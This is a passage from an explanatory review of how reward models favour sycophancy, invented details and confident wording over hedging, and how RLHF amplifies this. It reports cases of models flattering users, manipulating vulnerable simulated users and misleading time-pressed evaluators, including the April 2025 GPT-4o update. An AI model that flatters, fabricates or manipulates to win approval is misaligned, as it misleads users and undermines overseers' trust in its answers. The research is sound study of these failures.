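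Part of the problem was that people disagreed with one another. The study's agreement rate for sycophancy was 74.1%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Only about 22% of the pairs with a clear majority therefore had a unanimous one, compared with the 25% expected if each vote were a coin flip. Raters could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity less likely, but the human majority was clearly an unstable standard here. The result is no evidence that these reward models favoured agreement more than people did, and it is little evidence of which of them judged individual answers better.

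The AI judges in the same study behaved quite differently: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of pairs. This is a serious problem for any test that uses an AI judge as its standard, because if the judge also favours agreement, J(A) rises above 0.5 and agreement no longer counts as a bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used a later Claude model, which may have had different preferences. They also removed candidates that people wouldn't find undesirable, but this could only remove false alarms, not recover biases hidden by the judge's own preferences.

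Their search did confirm that the reward model favours one form of praise. When users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, telling them that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism raised the score by 0.24 to 1.05 points, depending on the rewriter. The judge preferred this version in only 9–36% of pairs. The praise makes a claim about the user's thinking, so it is closer to sycophancy than to politeness. The measured gain may be too small, because the researchers used the original answers as the versions without praise, and about a third of those already contained it.

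In the same conversations, suggesting a mental health professional in case of distress raised the score by 2.46 to 3.20 points, but the judge preferred the response with the suggestion in 17–26% of pairs. This is also one of the ten confirmed biases. Besides sounding considerate, the suggestion gives advice and can imply that the user's belief is a symptom, so it changes the content as well as the tone. It can also turn a bare refusal into a longer answer, as in the contrail example.

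Natural data offer some evidence against a general preference for agreement. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled whether each answer adopted the user's framing without questioning it. Their reward models were markedly less accurate on unseen pairs in which only the user's preferred answer did this. These pairs should have been easy if the models had learned to reward accepting the user's framing. None of these studies directly tests whether a reward model will score agreement with a false statement above a correction. That test requires prompts in which the user gives a wrong answer.

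### Vagueness, polish and invented details

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the reward models differed from human choices much more on vagueness than on sycophancy. The vague answers touched on many aspects of a question without explaining any of them. The reward models preferred these answers in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. Vagueness is a failure of substance, since a vague answer can sound thorough while giving the user little to act on. Three of the researchers made the human judgments for vagueness because the questions required expert knowledge. They knew the purpose of the study, unlike the crowd-workers who judged the other features.

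A reward model's strong preference can be more reasonable than a milder one if people share it. The models preferred lists and other structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people liked them about as much, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The models preferred longer answers less often, 60.1% of the time, but this was an error because people chose them only 33.7% of the time.

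Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these errors in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the paired edits, the reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. Across all five features, the average correlation between more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Reward models may amplify weak patterns in their training data, though people may also notice jargon more easily when it is the main difference between two answers. Retraining on paired edits reduced the models' preference for jargon and vagueness.

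Polished wording may have a similar effect. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used language-model explanations and small edits to look for biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It identified six suspected biases, including polished or prestigious language, redundant elaboration and quantified uncertainty. The search used only 50 pairs of answers, so its results are more useful for choosing features to test than for estimating how much they matter. Prestigious language is also different from courtesy, since a cold answer can contain plenty of it.

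The largest effect on honesty came from prompts about plausible-sounding events that never happened. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency raised the score by 1.10 to 1.29 points. In one example, the original answer said it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewriter added a denial from the paper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe".

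This led the researchers to test a broader feature, which they wrote by hand before seeing the final results. The rewriter had to add specific false details that were not obviously wrong, without changing the answer's length, style or tone, or whether it refused the request. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the answers with them in only 15.6% of pairs. A 2.52-point lead corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula.

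This feature is separate from the 17 candidates and concerns the substance of the answer, not its politeness. The answer becomes less honest, and its score goes up when it should go down. The increase is more than twice that from "Hope this helps!" in the same reward model, though the two tests used different kinds of prompts.

### When style and substance conflict

Measuring the effect of tone alone doesn't show whether a reward model will prefer a worse answer because of its tone. RM-Bench tests this kind of conflict, but only with length and formatting. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model picked the right answer. The figures come from *Patterning in Practice* by Wang and colleagues, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) first reported those for the three newer models.

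| Reward model | Style favours right answer | Same style | Style favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The difference between the first and last columns shows how much style interferes with correctness. It is 46.8 points for the Gemma model but only 4.1 for the best model in the table. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since Nemotron, the largest model here, still drops by 24.9 points.

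On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picks the right answer 86.5% of the time even when style favours the wrong one. Yet the same model gave higher scores for triple spaces, "Hope this helps!" and invented details. A high score on RM-Bench is good evidence that a reward model resists misleading length and formatting, but not that it resists features the benchmark leaves out, such as politeness. A version of RM-Bench with blunt and warm answers would measure the effect of politeness.

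EVALUESTEER includes warmth among its styles, but it tests style against a user's values instead of correctness. Ghate and colleagues gave each model a profile of a user's values and preferred style. The model then chose between an answer that matched the user's values but was written in a style the user disliked, and one in the preferred style that fitted the values less well. When not told whether values or style mattered more, the six models favoured the style match by an average of 32.83 percentage points (roughly 66% to 34%). The gap was largest, at 46.6 points, for Skywork-Qwen, one of the two trained reward models.

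The profiles contained about 200 statements about values but only four about style, so the relevant value might have been hard to find. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value, and style still outweighed values.

The result shows that these models matched a user's taste in wording more readily than the user's views. A reward model with that tendency could give a high score to an answer in the tone a user likes even when its content doesn't suit them. The result doesn't mean that the models preferred warmth, because a user whose profile asked for cold wording should have received cold wording. Neither answer was more accurate or more effective.

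## How reward models score agreement with a wrong user and honest uncertainty

When a question has a known answer, researchers can test whether a reward model scores a pleasing answer above a true one. They have the user suggest a wrong answer, then compare the scores for a reply that agrees and a reply that answers correctly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five open reward models and also tested how the models score admissions of uncertainty.

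Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the Llama-based 8B model that gave higher scores to triple spaces and invented details. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The roughly 27,000 test questions cover school mathematics (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench) and general questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA).

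### Agreement with right and wrong suggestions

Each reward model first scored the answer options with no hint from the user, and the researchers kept only the questions where the right option scored highest. They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 5" to the user's message and scored the options again. The answers were bare statements like "The answer is 6", so praise and warm wording did not affect the scores.

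| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Chose the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The ideal figures are 0% in the first column, for wrong suggestions, and 100% in the second, for right ones, because every model had already ranked the right answer first. Both columns are needed because a reward model could score perfectly on the first by always contradicting the user, or on the second by always agreeing.

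The AllenAI model almost always agreed with the user when the user was right, but it also chose the user's wrong answer more than half the time. DeBERTa had the highest rate of agreement with wrong users, but it looks more erratic than deferential, because it failed to choose the right answer in about 40% of cases even when the user had endorsed it.

Some of this "caving" may come from models that had no firm ranking to begin with, because the filter doesn't exclude questions a model got right by chance. If a question has four options, a model that scores them at random will rank the right one first a quarter of the time.

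The results by subject fit that explanation. Skywork-Llama-8B chose the user's wrong answer on 11.7% of the PlausibleQA questions and 51.0% of the mathematics questions. The AllenAI model did so on 26.5% and 75.6%. When an answer is only a number, a reward model has no working to check, so the user's opinion may affect the score more. The models might choose the correct answer more often if it showed its steps.

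Following the user can also correct a reward model's mistakes. On questions that the AllenAI model had first ranked wrongly, it switched to the user's right answer 70–96% of the time, depending on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B did so 27–50% of the time. A reward model that ignored users entirely would lose these corrections. Fein and colleagues found that removing agreement from the models' internal activations also removed some of their agreement with users who were right.

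The test covers only one way of stating an opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark for assistants, cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. "Could it be 5?" might therefore affect a reward model's scores differently than "I think the answer is 5".

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) also found a reward for sycophancy, using a different method. They turned the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave into a long rubric. To score an answer for sycophancy, they removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated fresh answers and checked whether the substance changed. This separates sycophancy from sincere agreement, which would remain without the user's opinion. Language models then ranked answers using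 the same document, and the researchers fitted a weight to each rubric item to predict the rankings. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the document discourages it. Because AI models produced the rankings, the result doesn't show what human raters would reward.

By contrast, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, reports that a Skywork model and ArmoRM, another open reward model, both strongly penalised sycophantic answers. But that test used only two pairs of answers, so it is weak evidence compared with results from thousands of questions.

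### The right order for hedged answers

For uncertainty, Fein and colleagues set out an order that a reward model should follow on tasks it can do. If a user asks for 18 − 12, the answers should rank like this, from best to worst:

1. "The answer is 6."
2. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 6."
3. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 5."
4. "The answer is 5."

In symbols, with C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty:

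r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A direct right answer is the most useful, so it should score highest. A hedged right answer should still score higher than any wrong answer, because correctness matters more than directness. A hedged wrong answer should score higher than a direct wrong one, because it at least warns the user to check.

The last step in this order determines whether a policy gains anything by admitting doubt. Suppose its answer has a chance p of being right. Let a be the score it loses by hedging a right answer, r(C) − r(C+U), and b the score it gains by hedging a wrong one, r(I+U) − r(I). On average, hedging changes the score by

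(1 − p)b − pa

If a and b are both positive, hedging raises the expected score whenever p is below b / (a + b). With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, the policy should hedge when it is less than two-thirds sure. But if the reward model scores hedged wrong answers below direct wrong ones, b is negative and hedging lowers the expected score at every level of confidence, so the policy scores best by sounding certain even when it is almost certainly wrong.

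The five reward models mostly showed this second pattern. The first two columns below give results on MMLU, the largest question set. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across all four sets when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged right beats direct wrong | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
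| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 |

Confident wrong answers usually scored higher than hedged wrong ones in 19 of the 20 combinations of the five models and the question sets. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average when the right answer was hedged. In 15 of the 20 combinations, a direct wrong answer scored higher than a hedged right one more often than the reverse.

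The reward models' reliability made little difference to how they scored hedging. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 87–100% of the time, even on questions whose answers it had ranked wrongly.

Length may account for part of the penalty. The hedged sentence is seven words longer than the direct one, and the researchers did not test an equally long sentence without a hedge. In a separate test on mathematics problems, the four newer models were less accurate when the right answer was wordy, while DeBERTa was much more accurate. DeBERTa also has the smallest hedging penalty, which is consistent with a length effect, but five models are too few to confirm one.

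### Stated confidence

An earlier experiment avoids the length problem by changing only a confidence rating. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then ended each answer with a random low (0–3) or high (7–10) rating.

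On the original pairs, ArmoRM scored the better answer higher 92% of the time. When the researchers gave it two copies of the same worse answer, it chose the copy with the high rating 87% of the time. When they changed one line of text so that the worse answer had the high rating and the better answer had the low one, it chose the worse answer in 59% of pairs.

All 15 publicly released models in the comparison preferred high confidence ratings on the worse answers. The effect depended heavily on the prompt's instruction to state confidence. Without that instruction, 13 of the 15 still leaned toward high ratings, but ArmoRM's preference for them on identical worse answers fell from 87% to 53%, and it chose the confident worse answer over the hesitant better one in only 11% of pairs. A reward model may therefore treat confidence as a mark of quality mainly when the prompt asks for it.

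High confidence deserves a high score when the answer is right, so Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward models' preference for confidence tracked their accuracy. They correlated the confidence label each model preferred (low, medium or high) with whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the AllenAI model and practically zero for DeBERTa. The better models' preference for confidence was therefore only weakly justified.

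### Why hedging loses points

Human preference data contain a mild version of the same bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) searched several preference datasets for hedges and for emphatic phrases that signal certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. But annotators also slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones, so they seemed to dislike doubt without especially liking displays of certainty. A later review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), describes the same pattern in reward models, which score plain statements above emphatic ones and give hedged statements negative scores.

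Leng and colleagues compared answers with high confidence ratings to answers with low ones, so their comparison can't distinguish a reward model that raises scores for high ratings from one that only lowers scores for low ratings. Scoring a third version of each answer, with no rating, would distinguish the two.

People don't always give hedged answers lower scores. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), hedges made no significant difference to the verdicts of nine annotators who graded answers against a reference answer, but AI judges were biased against hedges. People may rely on confident wording mostly when they can't check the facts, and many preference raters can't check them.

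Hedges can also be evidence of a mistake. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that finished assistants' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% of their unhedged ones. A reward model trained on answers like these could learn to score hedged answers lower because hedges often accompany errors, much as the toy-box model learned colour instead of size. That shortcut would help it on typical pairs of answers, but it would also penalise the policy for honest warnings, which are already scarce, since 75.3% of the assistants' wrong answers carried no hedge.

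### Why "reward models like politeness" is too coarse

A tactful person might agree with a friend's mistaken claim or say "I'm not sure, but I think it's the other way round." Both replies are gentle, but only the second is honest. The reward models in these tests often scored agreement higher and nearly always lowered the score for hedging, so they don't reward gentle wording in itself.

A softened correction may therefore score lowest, since it both contradicts the user and expresses doubt. If the two effects add up, a policy would score better by correcting the user bluntly, and sometimes better still by agreeing. None of these studies tested hedged corrections of a user's wrong suggestion, so the size of the joint effect is unknown. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately, because an evaluator that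 looks only for surface agreement can mistake politeness or admitted uncertainty for endorsement of a false premise.

The penalty for hedging may also be specific to factual questions. Cheng and colleagues found that raters preferred more indirect language in personal advice, where "you might consider talking to her" softens a suggestion without expressing doubt about a fact. Fein and colleagues tested one hedging phrase in single-sentence answers, whereas reward models usually score whole replies. Their test of agreement also covers only factual sycophancy, not flattery or approval of bad conduct. The models they tested have at most 8 billion parameters, and three share a training method. The reward models used for commercial assistants could behave better or worse.

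Later tests of open models haven't closed these gaps. In *BiasReducer* (September 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicted with the voters' choice. The models agreed with the voters in only 20–51% of pairs. The one Skywork-Reward-V2 model tested, which has 1.7 billion parameters, agreed in 23%. However, the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, and the overall figures don't separate the effects of agreeing with the user or sounding confident from those of other style features.

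A bias in a reward model's scores also doesn't guarantee the same bias in the policy trained on them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama assistant against Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalises hedging heavily. The assistant's stated confidence stayed at its starting level until the researchers added a penalty for long answers. However, Shapira and colleagues found that a reward model's bias toward agreement predicted whether a policy would become more sycophantic.

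## How training turns a small difference in score into flattery

A reward model that scores agreement slightly above correction can make an assistant far more agreeable, or barely change it. The effect depends on how often the assistant agreed before training, how strongly training pushes toward high scores, and whether a few answers get extreme scores. Shapira and colleagues derived these relationships mathematically and tested them on open reward models.

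### Reweighting the starting policy

For each prompt, RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model (the base policy) looks for the policy π that maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the pressure: the larger it is, the less the policy loses by moving. The best policy under this goal has a simple form:

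π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here exp(t) means e^t, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 2, if one answer scores 1 point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

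Now let g be 1 for answers that have some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 for the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the trait's frequency by

new frequency − old frequency = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base policy's answers. It is positive when answers with the trait have a higher average exp(βr) than answers without it. Training then makes the trait more common, even if the trait itself doesn't raise the score and the high scores come from something that tends to accompany it.

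The formula describes an ideal result. Real algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard method for RLHF) only approximate it, because computing power and the model's capacity are limited.

### A worked example with two kinds of answer

Suppose a user states a false belief and every answer either agrees or corrects it. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, m₁ the average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over correcting ones. Then

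change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀

Suppose 40% of answers agree at first, every agreeing answer scores 1.0, every correcting answer scores 0.5, and β = 2. Then m₁ = e² ≈ 7.39, m₀ = e¹ ≈ 2.72, and Z ≈ 4.59. Agreement rises by 0.24 × 4.67 / 4.59, or about 0.24, from 40% to 64%.

Best-of-4 returns a correction only if all four samples are corrections, which happens 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time, so agreement rises to 87%. A lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as the half-point lead.

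If only 2% of answers agree at first, p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 to about 0.02, and the same scores raise agreement to only about 5%. A policy that rarely agrees with the wrong answer is therefore fairly safe from a biased reward model, at least under mild pressure. The table applies the same scores under stronger pressure.

| Agreement at the start | β = 2 | β = 10 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
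| 40% | 64% | 99% | 87% | over 99% |
| 2% | 5% | 75% | 8% | 28% |

A smaller lead can also turn a mild preference among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the assistant. The HH-RLHF raters' mild preference for answers that let a mistake pass corresponded to a lead of roughly 0.3 points. If a reward model learned exactly that lead, agreement would rise from 40% to 55% at β = 2 and to 93% at β = 10.

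### Rare answers with extreme scores

So far, every answer of a given kind has had the same score. When scores vary, training can favour the kind of answer with the lower average score, because exp(βr) gives so much weight to the highest scores.

Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 19 in 20 corrections score 0 and the twentieth, perhaps an unusually clear explanation, scores 3. Corrections then average 0.15. At β = 1, agreement rises from 40% to 48%, as you would expect from the averages. At β = 2, it falls to 19%, because the few corrections that score 3 now outweigh all the other answers combined.

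The reversal can also favour flattery. With the scores swapped, every correction scores 1, one agreeing answer in 20 scores 3, and the rest score 0. Agreement falls to 32% at β = 1 but rises to 66% at β = 2. A developer who checked only the average scores would conclude that this reward model favours correction.

Best-of-N responds differently because it depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Shapira and colleagues give the change as N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. The rare flattering answer has the same rank whether it scores 3 or 300. In the swapped example, best-of-4 reduces agreement from 40% to about 10%, while training at β = 2 increases it. So a reward model that looks safe under best-of-N may still produce flattery when used to train a policy.

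Paired-edit tests usually report an average difference in score, which is a reliable guide only when β is small. Under strong pressure, testers also need to examine the highest-scoring answers of each kind.

### When raters' choices create the gap

The gap in average scores comes from the raters. For a given prompt, take every possible pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and let P be the chance that raters choose the agreeing one. The bias is

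B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

The logarithm reverses the Bradley–Terry formula, turning a probability back into a difference between scores. If that formula fits the raters' choices perfectly and the reward model has unlimited data, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when B is above 0. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, don't contribute to B.

Raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a negative B. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of pairs, but agreeing answers score 0.09 points lower on average, because the rare large losses outweigh the many narrow wins. We therefore can't predict what a reward model will learn just from how often raters prefer agreement.

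Real reward models also fit their data imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that a positive B still produces a positive gap if B is large enough compared with the fitting error. For example, if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and differ by 2 percentage points on average, a B above 0.22 is enough. That threshold is fairly high for biases as mild as those in the public datasets.

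### The test on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur, using factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to include pressure from the user. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user rejects the assistant's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and to correct any mistakes. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

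Each of the three reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on about 30–40% of prompts, and the share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. They favoured correction on the rest. A policy can learn to behave differently on different prompts, so training can make it more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on the others.

The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Some of this follows almost by definition, because the same reward model scored the answers in both steps. The more informative result is that the score gap on one model's answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another's.

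An existing open model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not train the model themselves against the reward models they had measured.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect tone, since an encouraging manner could have raised the scores of the agreeing answers. The two sets of instructions could produce different styles as well as different positions, and the study did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. Some prompts also suit the test poorly. For example, one asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

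When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N with the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, the selected answers gave in to users' suggestions and repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it. The two methods can give different results for the reasons above, but the study did not test whether extreme scores caused this difference.

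A model can be sycophantic before preference training begins, so that training is not the only possible source. When the reward does increase sycophancy, the same mathematics can be used to derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an update making a deployed assistant sycophantic is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI later wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

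OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as one of the signals the company generally uses to shape its models.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on those ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

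A modest change in the weighting of two reward signals could increase agreement even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores correction 0.5 points above agreement, while the user-feedback signal scores agreement 1 point above correction. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, correction leads by 0.2. If the weights are 60% and 40%, agreement leads by 0.1. At β = 10, with a model that initially agrees 40% of the time, the first weighting reduces agreement to 8% and the second raises it to 64%.

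OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the model. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. A company that uses users' approval both to train a model and to test it can mistake flattery for improvement.

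The episode is good evidence that an update to a widely used assistant can make it noticeably more sycophantic and still pass the developer's tests, but much weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and neither account gives the weights of the signals, the sycophancy rate before and after, or results from training runs that left out one change at a time. So outsiders can't tell whether the ratings alone would have made the update sycophantic, or whether it would have been sycophantic without them.

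Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI was using the ratings as an additional reward for the first time. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. The first account describes the ratings as an established part of shaping models, so OpenAI may have used them in other ways before. The people who gave these ratings also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophantic rewards.

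### What other companies' user feedback rewarded

Meta has published a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot users would give a heart, or "Love", reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this signal alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version received at least a million prompts.

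| Weight on Love signal | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Length hardly changed, so longer answers don't explain the result. Farewells also became more common because they covaried with hearts. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking.

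This is direct evidence that rewarding users' reactions can make a deployed model warmer while its score for helpfulness falls. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with more false claims, but they found their Love reward model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The helpfulness figures come from another reward model, not from users' success at their tasks. The 28% increase is relative, since users gave hearts to about 0.13% of messages instead of 0.10%.

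Training a chatbot to score higher on a reward model can also reduce the engagement a company wants. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Llama 3.1 and optimised for engagement. A reward model trained on user conversations gave version 12 a win rate of 70.7% against its predecessor, above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, gave it a win rate of only 43.7%. In the A/B test, the measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Emoji use had jumped in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 had raised the same engagement measure by 18.2%, so excess emojis alone can't explain the drop.

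An average across all users can hide serious harm to a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others appropriately. The reweighting formula allows this because it applies to each prompt separately, so a policy can change its answers to users who reveal a weakness without changing its answers to anyone else. Simulated users may be easier to identify than real ones, so the result shows that targeting is possible but doesn't establish how common it would be.

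### The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

A model can win approval without being right by flattering people or by defending a wrong answer persuasively. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary training produces such persuasive defences. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

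After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were barely more correct. Approval on the story questions rose by 6.0 percentage points with one reward model and 9.4 with another, and approval in programming rose by 14.3 points. With one of the story reward models, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before RLHF. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard practice, unlike earlier experiments that had deliberately trained models to deceive.

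Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged that description after examining the code. Their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the reward model for the story task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could score an argument on whether it sounded convincing but could not check it. The code also cut the stories given to the policy from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) to fewer than 500, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened versions no longer contained enough to determine the answer. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

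Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in a setup that gave both models the full story, used a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes. The reward rose along with accuracy.

But the missing story doesn't fully explain the original result. When the critics withheld the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but unlike in the original setup, it didn't fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or another change must therefore have mattered too, so the article's evidence doesn't support its statement that the two information problems were entirely responsible.

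The critics also reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Their objection applies less to the programming result, where the reward came from running two simple tests on each program, though the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, since human evaluators often can't check everything either. The original paper did not disclose the limits, and many readers would not consider it standard practice to use a reward model that never sees the story.

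The human results still show that evaluators under time pressure accepted more wrong answers from these models after training, but they are poor evidence of how often normal RLHF has that effect. The rerun is more useful for understanding what kinds of answers score well. When a reward model can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, training can raise the score only through features such as confidence, fluency and tone. Correctness can become the easier way to raise the score if the reward model has a way to check answers.

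### Unwanted traits that spread alongside quality

A trait can also spread when raters don't like it, provided that it tends to appear in better answers. To demonstrate this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it sometimes wrote a good answer that mentioned "AI" and sometimes a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

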